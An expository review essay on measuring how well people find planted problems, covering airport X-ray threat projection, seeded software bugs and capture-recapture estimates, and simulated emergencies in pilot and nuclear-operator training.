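A score is valid to the extent that it reflects the ability it is meant to measure. A reliable score can still be invalid if, for example, it reflects skill at spotting computer graphics rather than real weapons. To assess validity, researchers need separate evidence of how well the same screeners find real weapons. The best available evidence comes from covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint.

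Covert tests are realistic but scarce. According to the 1998 patent, screeners would soon learn to recognise a single tester, so an airport needs several, and measuring individual performance this way would be costly. For this analysis, Buser and colleagues had an average of 1,072 projections per screener but only 2.5 covert tests, with 1,184 tests of cabin baggage in total. They compared each test result with the same screener's hit rate on projections in the half-year before and after the test, allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

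Screeners with better projection scores found more real items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of finding the item. (The results table gives an odds ratio of 1.463, which matches the coefficient printed beside it, but the text gives 1.481.) The standard error in the table implies a 95% confidence interval for this increase of about 25% to 72%. Since screeners found 79% of the items overall, a screener one standard deviation above average would find roughly 85%, and one who was one standard deviation below average would find roughly 72%. This difference is useful but far too small to predict how one person will do on one test.

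The difficulty of the test mattered much more. The odds of finding an item in the hardest category were about an eighth of those in the easiest. Some of this gap may come from hindsight, because the quality-control team reassessed the difficulty after each test, when it could know whether the screeners had missed the item.

Screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who finds 90% of projections should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. That is sensible advice, but the size of the gap depends on how well the covert testers hid the items, and a terrorist may hide a weapon better or worse than they did.

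Projection scores and covert-test results both count only hits, a further problem that more covert tests would not solve. A screener who stops bags on slight suspicion will do well on both, even if she is no better than her colleagues at telling a bomb from a radio. Hofer and Schwaninger's screeners differed greatly in how often they raised alarms on bags without a projection, so some of the relationship that Buser and colleagues found could come from differences in criterion rather than sensitivity. This may not matter to an airport that mainly wants to catch weapons, but it would matter to a research group if its highest-scoring reviewer was the one who queried everything.

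Evidence from the United States is mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) had Transportation Security Administration officers search 72 simulated bags on a tablet. Officers who did well were faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. According to Buser and colleagues, the study's projection scores and covert test results correlated at 0.31 in one set of data and not at all in another, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of projection scores remained unclear. If each officer took only a few covert tests, chance could have hidden a real relationship.

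Both groups have commercial ties to this field. In a 2017 poster about the tablet test, Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance. Two members of Buser's team also work for CASRA, which supplies projection libraries and software for analysing the scores. The relationship Buser and colleagues found is statistically strong, but it comes from one airport and the data are confidential, so a replication by researchers without commercial ties would be valuable.

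### Can screeners recognise the fakes?

The most obvious objection to projection is that screeners may learn to recognise fakes instead of weapons. Chiara Bassetti, who interviewed screeners and watched them work, reported that they recognised some projections because the images looked artificial.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how common this problem is. They showed 51 professional screeners a sample of 600 projections from an airport, with at least 12 people rating each. The screeners judged that 24% contained an artefact, a visible flaw in how the software had inserted the item. For example, the item might pass through the heel of a shoe or seem to float at an angle above a neatly packed laptop. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems.

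Most of the problems came from trays of loose items, such as shoes, jackets and wallets. Of the projections onto trays, 65% had an artefact or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% of those onto bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more items into bags, especially cluttered ones, but keeping some on trays so that screeners keep checking them.

The raters knew that every image contained a fake, had plenty of time, and could make a red frame appear around the item, so the 34% figure doesn't mean that screeners recognise a third of the fakes at work. An unrealistic scene doesn't help a screener find the gun, since she has to see it before she can notice that its position is absurd. Such images make the test too easy, but she is still looking for weapons. Artefacts are more worrying because a strange edge or angle could attract her attention by itself, and she might start searching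 for artefacts instead of weapons. There may also be flaws that affect people without their noticing, which a survey of opinions can't detect.

In the covert tests, screeners' projection scores predicted who found the knife. A real knife in a real bag has no artefacts, so this suggests that screeners did not rely entirely on artefacts to find projections. The artefacts probably inflate everyone's score and add some noise without making the scores meaningless.

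Planted bugs could have artefacts too. A reviewer might notice that one line uses a different naming style from the rest of the file, or that someone edited it after the experiment ended. She would then score a hit without understanding what was wrong.

### Does projection help screeners find real weapons?

There appears to be no field study of whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues defend projection on the grounds that people miss rare targets and that feedback motivates them, but they rely on research about prevalence and feedback, not on a trial at working checkpoints. Buser and colleagues show that screeners with better projection scores find more real items, but everyone in their study saw projections, so there was no comparison group to show whether projection had improved their detection.

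The laboratory evidence is only moderately encouraging. Projection raises the share of bags that seem to contain a weapon from almost zero to a few per cent, and in the experiments on rare targets, people still missed many targets at that rate. Bursts of pictures helped them, but half of the pictures in those bursts contained a weapon. A few fakes may be much better than none, but those experiments did not test that.

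Projection could even do harm. When a screener presses the button to report a bomb and is told that the bag contains no projection, she should be alarmed, because whatever she saw is really there. But if she has seen hundreds of bombs on her screen and all were fake, then every earlier time she got that message there was no bomb, so she may relax instead. Buser and colleagues, citing a 2009 paper by Schwaninger, warn that screeners who meet threats only through projection may wrongly assume such a bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests as well, so that screeners expect some threats to be real. Covert tests also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which projection can't assess.

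An airport could settle the question by switching projection on for some teams and off for others, and running the same covert tests on both. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 84%, it would need roughly 950 tests with projection and 950 without, and more if results within each team tend to be similar. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied produced 1,184 usable tests in four years.

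## Can planted bugs show what a software review missed?

Planted bugs can give a rough estimate of how many natural bugs a review missed, if reviewers find both kinds about equally easily. If natural bugs are harder to find, the estimate can be several times too low, and the reviewers' results will not reveal the error. Airports use planted items mainly to judge screeners, whereas software engineers have mostly wanted to judge the software, to decide whether to release it or review it again.

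### Estimating how many bugs remain

Harlan Mills's estimate treats the share of planted bugs that a reviewer finds as the share of natural bugs she has found. Let S be the number of planted bugs, s the number of those that she finds, n the number of natural bugs she finds, and N the unknown total of natural bugs. Then

n ÷ N ≈ s ÷ S, so N ≈ n × S ÷ s

Suppose a colleague plants 20 bugs, and the reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 natural bugs. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 15, or 40 natural bugs, so about 10 are left.

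This assumes that she is as likely to find a natural bug as a planted one. If she is only half as likely to, the same results would mean she has found 37.5% of the natural bugs rather than 75%. There would then be 80 in total, with 50 left instead of 10.

| Chance of finding a natural bug, compared with a planted one | Natural bugs in total | Natural bugs left |
|---|---|---|
| One third higher | 30 | 0 |
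| Equal | 40 | 10 |
| One tenth lower | 44 | 14 |
| One fifth lower | 50 | 20 |
| Half | 80 | 50 |

The number of bugs left is much more sensitive to this assumption than the total number of bugs. If natural bugs are a fifth less likely to be found than planted ones, the total rises by a quarter but the number left doubles.

Luck also affects the estimate. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York, a program has 80 natural bugs and someone plants 20 more. A debugger then finds 25 bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, we would expect 5 of the 25 to be planted, which gives the correct estimate of 80 natural bugs. But if 6 are planted, the estimate falls to 63, and if only 4 are, it rises to 105. In about 85% of such reviews, the debugger would find between 3 and 7 planted bugs, giving estimates from 51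 to 147. Planting more bugs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct the estimate if planted bugs are easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Sorting bugs by difficulty can improve the estimate of how many natural bugs the software contains. Suppose a team plants 10 easy bugs and 10 hard ones. The reviewer finds 9 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones, along with 9 easy natural bugs and 9 hard ones. Overall, she has found 12 of the 20 planted bugs and 18 natural bugs, which suggests a total of 30 natural bugs. Estimating each group separately gives 10 easy natural bugs and 30 hard ones, or 40 altogether. The first estimate is too low because half of the planted bugs were easy, compared with a quarter of the natural ones. The method requires someone to judge how hard each natural bug was to find after the reviewer has found it, which is difficult to do fairly.

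### Are planted bugs as hard to find as natural ones?

The evidence conflicts on whether planted bugs are easier or harder to find than real ones. In 1984 Musa and colleagues argued that they are much easier to find, because it is hard to plant bugs like those programmers make by accident. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) give this as the reason Mills's method had proved inaccurate. But Andrews (2005) compared several kinds of fault in programs with large collections of test cases, and the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. In that case Mills's estimate would be too high, and a team might go on reviewing software that had few bugs left.

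*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a more direct test. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and produced 408 versions with one planted error each. They then measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors caused failures quickly and others hardly ever did, and the same was true of the natural errors. The researchers took this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find.

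That conclusion seems too generous. The experiment shows that planted errors can be as hard to find as natural ones, but Mills's formula requires the errors a team plants to be as hard to find as the natural errors in its own program, and their difficulty depends largely on who plants them. The researchers also measured how soon a program failed when it ran, not how easily a person notices a mistake when reading the code. An error that crashes a program only on 29 February might be obvious to someone who reads the line containing it.

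They also found that a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. For example, if a programmer has mistakenly started counting at 1 instead of 0, a planted error that shifts the count back will make the program work.

A team could check whether its planted bugs were as hard to find as natural ones by tracking the bugs that turn up after the review. If reviewers found 75% of the planted bugs but only half of the natural bugs known a year after release, the planted bugs were too easy, and the team can allow for that next time. But this check takes a long time, and 50% may still overstate the share of natural bugs the reviewers found, because some bugs will not have surfaced even after a year.

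### Using a second reviewer instead of planted bugs

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many bugs a piece of software contains, without anyone planting bugs. Two reviewers search the same code separately, and the bugs that the first one finds serve as the marked fish.

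If the first reviewer finds n₁ bugs, the second finds n₂, and m bugs appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose Anna finds 20 bugs and Ben finds 15, including 10 that Anna also found. Anna has found two thirds of the bugs Ben found, so she has probably found about two thirds of all the bugs. If her 20 are two thirds of the total, there are about 30 bugs (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together they have found 25, so about 5 are left.

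The estimate tends to be too low because some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs, which any reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, Anna and Ben will each find 20 bugs, and about 16.4 of these will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 24. Together they will find nearly 24 different bugs, so they will conclude that they have found almost all of them, although about 16 hard bugs remain.

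The estimate can also be too high. If Anna looks for security holes while Ben checks the arithmetic, few bugs will appear on both lists, even if both do a thorough job. The Polytechnic Institute's report describes such reviewers as "fishing in different waters". Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) met an extreme form of this in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. They followed 88 inspections of a compiler that professional developers were building at Lucent Technologies, and tried to use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects the code contained. They abandoned the attempt, partly because reviewers often found completely different sets of defects, which makes m zero and leaves the formula with no answer.

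Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. They used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had read eight documents (four documents in two versions), each with 15 to 29 known defects. Most or all of these were real mistakes from development that the experimenters had put back. Six to eight people read each document. Briand and colleagues combined the individual results to form every possible team of two or more reviewers, then compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the true number.

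Most estimates were too low. The researchers considered a method accurate enough if its typical error was no more than 20% and it didn't occasionally produce wild estimates. No method met this standard with two or three reviewers. Even the jackknife, one of the steadiest methods, was typically 27% too low with three reviewers. With four or more, methods that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others had the smallest typical errors, and the researchers recommended the jackknife. They also tried using the errors from earlier inspections to correct the estimates. They had theoretical doubts about this approach, which the data confirmed.

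The jackknife relies on bugs that only one reviewer found. If there are many of those, there are probably also many that nobody found. Its simplest form multiplies the number of bugs that only one reviewer found by (k − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of reviewers, and adds the result to the number of different bugs found. For Anna and Ben's program with 20 easy and 20 hard bugs, this gives about 27, or about 31 with four such reviewers. Both estimates are better than 24 but well short of the actual 40.

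Other corrections have had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, gave reviewers a document with spelling and grammatical errors. According to Briand and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate was too low. Separating the errors that more than 40% of reviewers had found from the rest improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Separating the errors that only one reviewer had found made it too high.

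Similar statistics may work better when a machine does the searching, because it can run millions of tests, while few teams can assign even four reviewers to each piece of code. *STADS* (2018) takes methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered and applies them to fuzzing, in which software automatically tries huge numbers of inputs to see whether a program misbehaves. The methods can estimate, for example, how likely further testing is to discover something new. In a preliminary study they performed well, even with a fuzzer that favours inputs similar to those that have already proved interesting.

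An important advantage of planted bugs over a second reviewer is that they can expose blind spots the reviewers share. If neither Anna nor Ben ever checks how a program handles time zones, capture-recapture won't reveal the omission, but a planted time-zone bug would, as long as the person who planted it did not have the same blind spot.

### What people find in programs with known bugs

Individuals' results differ widely in experiments on programs with known bugs, so a team has reason to measure its own reviewers instead of relying on a published average.

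*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) describes a study in which 59 highly experienced professionals looked for errors in a small program using seven methods. Reading through the code in a group worked about as well as testing it on a computer. The most effective methods, allowing for cost, used pairs of people who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings. Individuals varied enormously, and the types of error they could detect depended on the method.

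Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students test small programs for faults. There were four programs, with 34 known faults in total. At least 19 of these were made by accident during development, and the researchers planted some of the rest. Each participant tested three of the programs, using a different method on each. In one method, they read the code, worked out what it did and compared that with the specification. In the other two, they ran the program, either on inputs chosen from the specification or on inputs chosen to make every line of code run at least once.

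The share of faults the professionals found was 16 percentage points higher when they read the code than when they ran the programs (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). They also found about 1.5 more faults per hour when reading. They did better by reading even though they had mainly used specification-based testing in their jobs and Basili and Selby had left all comments out of the code, which made it harder to read. The students did no better by reading than by specification-based testing.

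When participants ran the programs, they noticed and reported only 70% of the faults visible in their own test results. Someone reviewing an experiment may likewise miss an error that is visible in the log, so giving reviewers more output will not necessarily help.

Years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found. After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found. These estimates correlated with the true share at 0.79 for code reading, but not at all for specification-based testing. Briand and colleagues cite a later study in which people's estimates of how much an inspection had found had a median error of zero.

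So a team that wants to know how much a review missed could ask the reviewer. This takes almost no effort, so there should be evidence that planted bugs work better before a team uses them instead. But a high correlation does not mean that the estimates are accurate, since reviewers who all claimed twice their true share would still produce a perfect correlation. Reviewers might also become less candid if their manager used the answers to judge them, and planted bugs would then be a useful check.

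Porter and colleagues' experiment at Lucent shows how much harder it is to measure reviewers in ordinary work. They randomly varied the number of reviewers in a team (one, two or four) and whether one or two teams inspected the code. None of this significantly changed how many defects the inspections found. But they did not know how many defects each piece of code contained, so they had to compare defects found per thousand lines, as if all the code were equally buggy, which they acknowledged was inaccurate. Planted bugs would have given them a known total, although the developers might have objected to extra bugs in a compiler that was due for delivery.

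### Bugs made by machines

Planting bugs by hand takes time, so software engineers often have a program do it. In mutation testing, software makes many copies of a program and makes one small change to each, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Each changed copy is called a mutant. Engineers then run their automatic tests on every mutant. If at least one test gives a different result than it gave on the original program, the tests have detected, or "killed", that mutant. If the tests kill 80 of 100 mutants, their score is 80%.

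Mutation testing measures the tests rather than a person. It assumes that programmers usually write code that is almost right, so small changes resemble their real mistakes. It also assumes that tests that catch simple errors will catch most complicated ones. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. They lower the score unless someone identifies and removes them.

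Andrews found that mutants behaved much like real faults, unlike faults that people planted by hand. This supports using mutants to compare automatic tests, but it is weak evidence about human reviewers. A test detects a fault only if the fault changes the output, however odd the code looks. A reviewer may notice the odd code at once, or may read past a fault that any test would expose. If "total = total + price" becomes "total = total − price", a test and a reviewer will probably both catch it. But if the programmer has misunderstood how customers get refunds, the code may look sensible, and no small change to a correct line would produce the same kind of mistake.

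Language models can plant more varied bugs. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller model, OpenAI-oss-20b, add bugs to human-written solutions to programming puzzles, of which 3,043 already contained human bugs and 1,361 were corrected versions. Each model had to add exactly one bug of a listed type, such as a faulty loop or condition, to each program without adding comments or changing the formatting. This produced 8,808 programs with a planted bug.

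The researchers automatically checked that each program was valid code, but this did not guarantee that the planted bug was plausible or that the program ran properly. Some of the changes may be harmless, so anyone using them to score reviewers would first have to confirm that each one does damage. Otherwise, a reviewer who rightly ignored a harmless change would be marked as missing a bug.

Granger and colleagues also had language models repair a sample of the programs. The models repaired fewer of those with both a human bug and a planted one, and none of the C++ programs in this group. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of bug interact, for example by hiding each other. That is possible, but a program with two bugs is harder to repair even if the bugs are unrelated. A model that could fix each bug half the time would fix both only a quarter of the time.

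A bug that a language model writes on request may also differ from one it makes by accident. When someone tells GPT-5 to break a loop, it starts from working code and changes one thing. When it introduces a bug by accident, it may have misunderstood the task and written the rest of the program accordingly. Granger and colleagues acknowledge that accidental faults would be more realistic, but say collecting enough of them was not feasible because researchers often cannot get access to the code or tell which parts a model wrote.

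A company that uses AI to write its own code could save each accidental bug a reviewer finds and later put it back into a copy of the same code for a different reviewer, much as the experimenters at NASA did with their requirements documents. These bugs would be realistic, but the collection would leave out any bug that every reviewer missed. Reviewers would therefore probably find a larger share of the saved bugs than of the natural ones, and Mills's formula would still underestimate how many natural bugs were left.

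## What do simulated failures teach pilots and nuclear operators?

Simulated failures teach crews to handle emergencies in the form they practised, but experienced pilots often struggle when the same emergency takes an unfamiliar form. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a small experiment in which the practice failures were varied and unannounced. Simulator exercises also test more skills than a baggage search or a code review does. A pilot who notices a fault still has to work out what it is and keep the aircraft flying, so a pilot who fails an exercise may have missed the fault, misdiagnosed it or carried out the procedure badly.

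### How an instructor fails an engine

A full flight simulator is a copy of a cockpit, usually on a moving platform, connected to a computer model of the aircraft. The instructor works from a script that sets the weather, the aircraft's starting position and the failures. Each failure has a trigger that the pilots can't see, such as a time, a speed, a height or an action by the pilots. In one experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, an engine failed as the aircraft reached 65 knots on the runway in one run, and as the pilot moved the lever to raise the landing gear in another. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the same simulator. When the pilots extended the flaps before landing, the left one stayed up, and the aircraft unexpectedly began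 to roll and turn.

The crew then responds as it would in flight. Because the script fixes the moment of the failure, a scorer can time each response precisely. The Delft researchers used a voice recorder to measure how long pilots took to name the broken system. They also recorded how the pilots set the throttles and whether they landed on the runway. Nobody can time a code reviewer this way, because the bug is already there when she opens the file.

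*The Effect of Expertise during Simulated Flight Emergencies on the Autonomic Response* describes the debrief after the exercise as crucial to learning, because it gets trainees to reflect and reveals how they approach problems. A pilot might misread a failure but still land safely by luck and get a fine score. Only a conversation about what she thought was happening would reveal the mistake.

A simulated failure isn't real, so nobody has to remove it afterwards. But pilots may still notice clues that one is coming. Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how quickly pilots could process information during an emergency, so they asked the pilots to click a button once when they heard an odd number and twice when they heard an even one. The scripted events always happened during a series of numbers, so pilots could have taken the numbers as a warning. The researchers therefore also played numbers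 at other times in some flights. A team that plants bugs will have a similar problem if, for example, the bugs only appear in experiments that one colleague submits.

### What the rules require

Commercial pilots return to the simulator twice a year, according to *Simulation training in radiation oncology*, which contrasts this with the one-off training common in cancer clinics. Regulators want the pilots' checks standardised so that the tests are comparable, but standardised checks are also predictable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has promoted an alternative called evidence-based training since 2013. Airlines that adopt it choose scenarios using data from accidents and ordinary flights, and assess general abilities such as decision-making instead of repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres.

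Regulators have also added training for upsets, in which an aircraft leaves its normal range of angles or speeds. Chen and colleagues report that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, include startle and surprise in this training. One such upset is a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Airlines can't safely practise full stalls with passengers aboard, so they use simulators. If a simulator doesn't behave as the aircraft would, pilots could learn a recovery that doesn't work in the air. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues therefore compared computer models of full stalls in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*.

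US reactor operators can renew their licences only if they have completed an approved requalification programme and passed its examinations and annual operating tests, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. If an operator does not meet these requirements, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require her to complete extra training and submit evidence of it before she returns to licensed duties (FindLaw).

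The operating test includes a walk through the plant and, usually, a simulator session. The eCFR defines a "plant-referenced simulator" as one that models the systems operators use in a specific plant's control room and lets them follow that plant's own procedures. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use and save each set of results for four years, or until newer results replace them, according to FindLaw. An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, sets the technical criteria. Industry and members of the public had pointed to problems with the technology and to how few plants had their own simulator, according to the Federal Register (2001), but the NRC made simulators part of operator testing in 1987.

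The NRC also regulates the planted failures. The current edition of its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* has applied to initial licensing exams since March 2022. According to NRC slides on an earlier edition, each scenario should contain at least two critical tasks, which examiners identify in advance. An event counts towards an operator's required minimum only if she must do something substantial that an examiner can verify. A scenario counts as significantly modified only if at least two of its events did not appear in the previous two NRC exams. An operator who studies past exams may therefore still recognise much of the test.

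Examiners check a draft test before anyone takes it. The current edition (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which reviewers reject 4 of 15 short practical tasks and 3 of 33 scenario events, or 14.6% of the items. A research group could check planted bugs in the same way by having a second person confirm that each bug matters and that a reviewer could reasonably find it.

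These rules ensure that the simulator's equipment is realistic, but they can't ensure that trainees have the same expectations as an operator on a quiet night shift in a real control room, who has no reason to think that anything will go wrong.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

The psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined what rehearsed tests measure in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies that matched those they had practised in training. Every pilot responded correctly every time.

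The researchers then presented the same emergencies in situations unlike those typical of training, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off, and pilots responded more slowly when they were surprised (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*).

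An airline that ran only the familiar version would conclude that all 18 pilots were ready for these emergencies. It also couldn't tell which of them needed help, because of the same ceiling effect that affected the screeners' scores. Even for familiar emergencies, the perfect result doesn't rule out mistakes by other pilots. If 15% of all Boeing 747 pilots would have made a mistake, a random sample of 18 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

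Geven attributes the result to the usual drills, which give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency. If a pilot knows a stall is coming, she rehearses the recovery without having to work out that the aircraft has stalled. This is plausible, but the unfamiliar situations may instead have been harder to fly, or the pilots may have recognised the problem and then performed badly because it shocked them.

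Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise more directly. They had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, so a pilot can know a procedure well and still carry it out badly because she didn't expect to need it. Differences in knowledge or training can't account for the result, since the same pilots flew both times.

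A drill for code reviewers could be misleading in the same way. If reviewers know that this month's exercise is about training data leaking into the test set, they will go straight to the lines that split the data. A high score would show that they can confirm a leak when they look for one, but it would be weak evidence that they would think to look without being told.

### Practice that varies

Airlines can't rehearse every possible failure. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, point out that modern aircraft can get into too many states for a checklist to cover each one. They want training to produce responses that pilots can adapt, instead of "brittle" ones that work only in the expected circumstances.

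The Delft landing gear experiment tested one way to do this. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 short runs, six with an engine failure during take-off, four with an engine failure near the runway and four with a rudder failure.

One group always knew what would fail and how to respond, and practised each type of failure in a long series of similar runs. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. These pilots tried to deal with it, learned afterwards what had failed and what to do, and then flew another run with the same type of failure. The researchers kept switching between types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and which engine failed. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

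The main test took place at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The stronger engine then pulls the aircraft round and makes it roll, and below 80 knots the controls are too weak to prevent this. A pilot who slows down to land and then adds power makes the problem worse. She can instead land faster than usual or approach steeply with little power, but neither group had learned these solutions during practice.

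| Result of the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| How easy the events were to understand (1–5, pilots' own ratings) | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| How surprising the events were (1–5, pilots' own ratings) | 2.50 | 3.10 |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who didn't reach the runway, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. The two groups' rates of successful landing differed by 70 percentage points. With only 20 pilots, that estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 27 to 87 points), but chance is an unlikely explanation. The varied group also had no obvious advantage at the start. The researchers did not assign everyone at random, but the three pilots they moved to balance the groups all went into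 the predictable group, and two of them were instructors.

Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control during practice, which may have taught them more than the variation did, but the difference remained significant when they were excluded.

The experiment shows less about how far the benefit extends. The pilots also faced a faulty airspeed indicator, a problem unrelated to their practice, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they handled it. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* (Van Oorschot, 2017) reports the same pattern, with better performance in a related surprise and no effect in an unrelated one. But this master's thesis seems to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. The pilots also took the test shortly after practising, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done as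 well six months later.

In the experiment, the varied group got surprises, a mixture of failures, different conditions and a chance to work out each failure before hearing the answer. Any of these could have produced the improvement. This matters for planted bugs because it would be easy to withhold the answer until a reviewer has tried to find the bug, but writing many versions of each bug would take a lot of work.

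Other researchers have tried teaching pilots what to do whenever something surprises them. In *Startle Effect Management*, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) developed a simple technique with the Dutch airline KLM and tried out the training on 40 of its pilots. Such techniques centre on a breathing exercise, after which the pilot rebuilds her understanding of the situation. According to *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, simulator studies found the techniques improved decisions, but anecdotal reports suggest pilots do not use them in full on real flights.

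Pilots may not use the methods they are taught, even in a simulator. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) taught 38 airline pilots a method by video and then gave them a scenario in which they could apply it. Only seven did, and many thought it unsuitable for the scenario and for ordinary flying. Reviewers may also agree with general advice such as "stop and question your assumptions" and then forget it.

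### Noticing, diagnosing and acting

In December 1994 a commuter aircraft was approaching Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina when an engine ignition light came on. The captain wrongly concluded that the engine had failed. According to US accident investigators, he then did not follow the procedures for an engine failure, for abandoning a landing on one engine or for recovering from a stall. The aircraft crashed, killing both pilots and 13 passengers.

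The pilot noticed something unusual but misdiagnosed it, and he carried out the procedures badly, including those for the failure he believed he had. The accident led to an industry study, co-chaired by Sallee and Gibbons (1998), of cases in which pilots did not respond appropriately to a single harmless engine malfunction.

Training can contribute to this sort of mistake if every warning light in the simulator means a real failure, because the pilot never has to decide that the engine is fine. Screeners who see only bags with weapons, or reviewers who see only code with bugs, would have the same trouble. Chen and colleagues' scenarios included a false stall alarm, set off when a bird hit a sensor, and a take-off and a landing in which nothing failed.

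Of the three skills, carrying out a known procedure has the clearest evidence, since all of Casner's pilots responded correctly when the emergency looked the way they expected. This skill also seems to survive long periods of automated flying better than Bainbridge feared. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Whether they kept the mental skills needed for manual flight seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. So regular practice at the controls may not be enough if a pilot's mind wanders while the automation is flying.

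Pilots under pressure can fail to apply a procedure they know. In 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, after it stalled and the crew pulled back on the controls, which makes a stall worse. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* attributes the crash to misjudgement after an unexpected stall, and Diarra and colleagues describe pulling back as an instinctive reflex. They distinguish startle, a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, which occurs when events do not fit a person's expectations. A loud bang may startle a pilot even if she expects it, and a slow fault may surprise her without making her jump.

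Chen and colleagues tested the effects of startle and surprise in 26 professional pilots, who flew eight scenarios each. The more startled the pilots said they were, the more slowly they responded to the spoken numbers, but surprise was not significantly associated with their speed. A bug in a file will not startle a reviewer, so she probably avoids some of the trouble pilots have in emergencies. She is more likely to share their trouble with diagnosis.

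Varied practice seems to have helped most with diagnosis. In the Delft test, pilots in the varied group rated the failures easier to understand and chose better power settings. But they weren't clearly faster at naming the failures. They took 22 seconds on average to name the engine failure, compared with 20.5 for the other group. Only 12 of the 20 pilots correctly named the rudder failure aloud, although all 20 said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. Varied practice may therefore have taught pilots how the aircraft would behave, enabling them to land it even if they couldn't say exactly what had broken.

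Reactor crews also have trouble when the usual symptoms are missing. The International HRA Empirical Study compared methods for predicting operators' errors with what 14 crews did in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews had to deal with a broken tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor's water turns separate water into steam. Such a break normally sets off radiation alarms on the steam side. When the alarms went off, nearly all the crews isolated the damaged generator in the time allowed. In a harder version, a steam pipe broke as well and the radiation readings gave no warning, so crews had to infer the leak from other signs, such as an unexpected water level. About half took too long. The crews were trained and had written instructions, but they had to recognise the problem before they could use the right procedure.

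An instructor who records only whether a crew succeeded would miss this distinction. The NRC's SACADA database, which collects results from operators' simulator training, records problems with detecting and understanding a fault separately from problems with the actions that follow. Someone running a drill for code reviewers could similarly ask a reviewer who reports a bug to explain what it does and how she would fix it.

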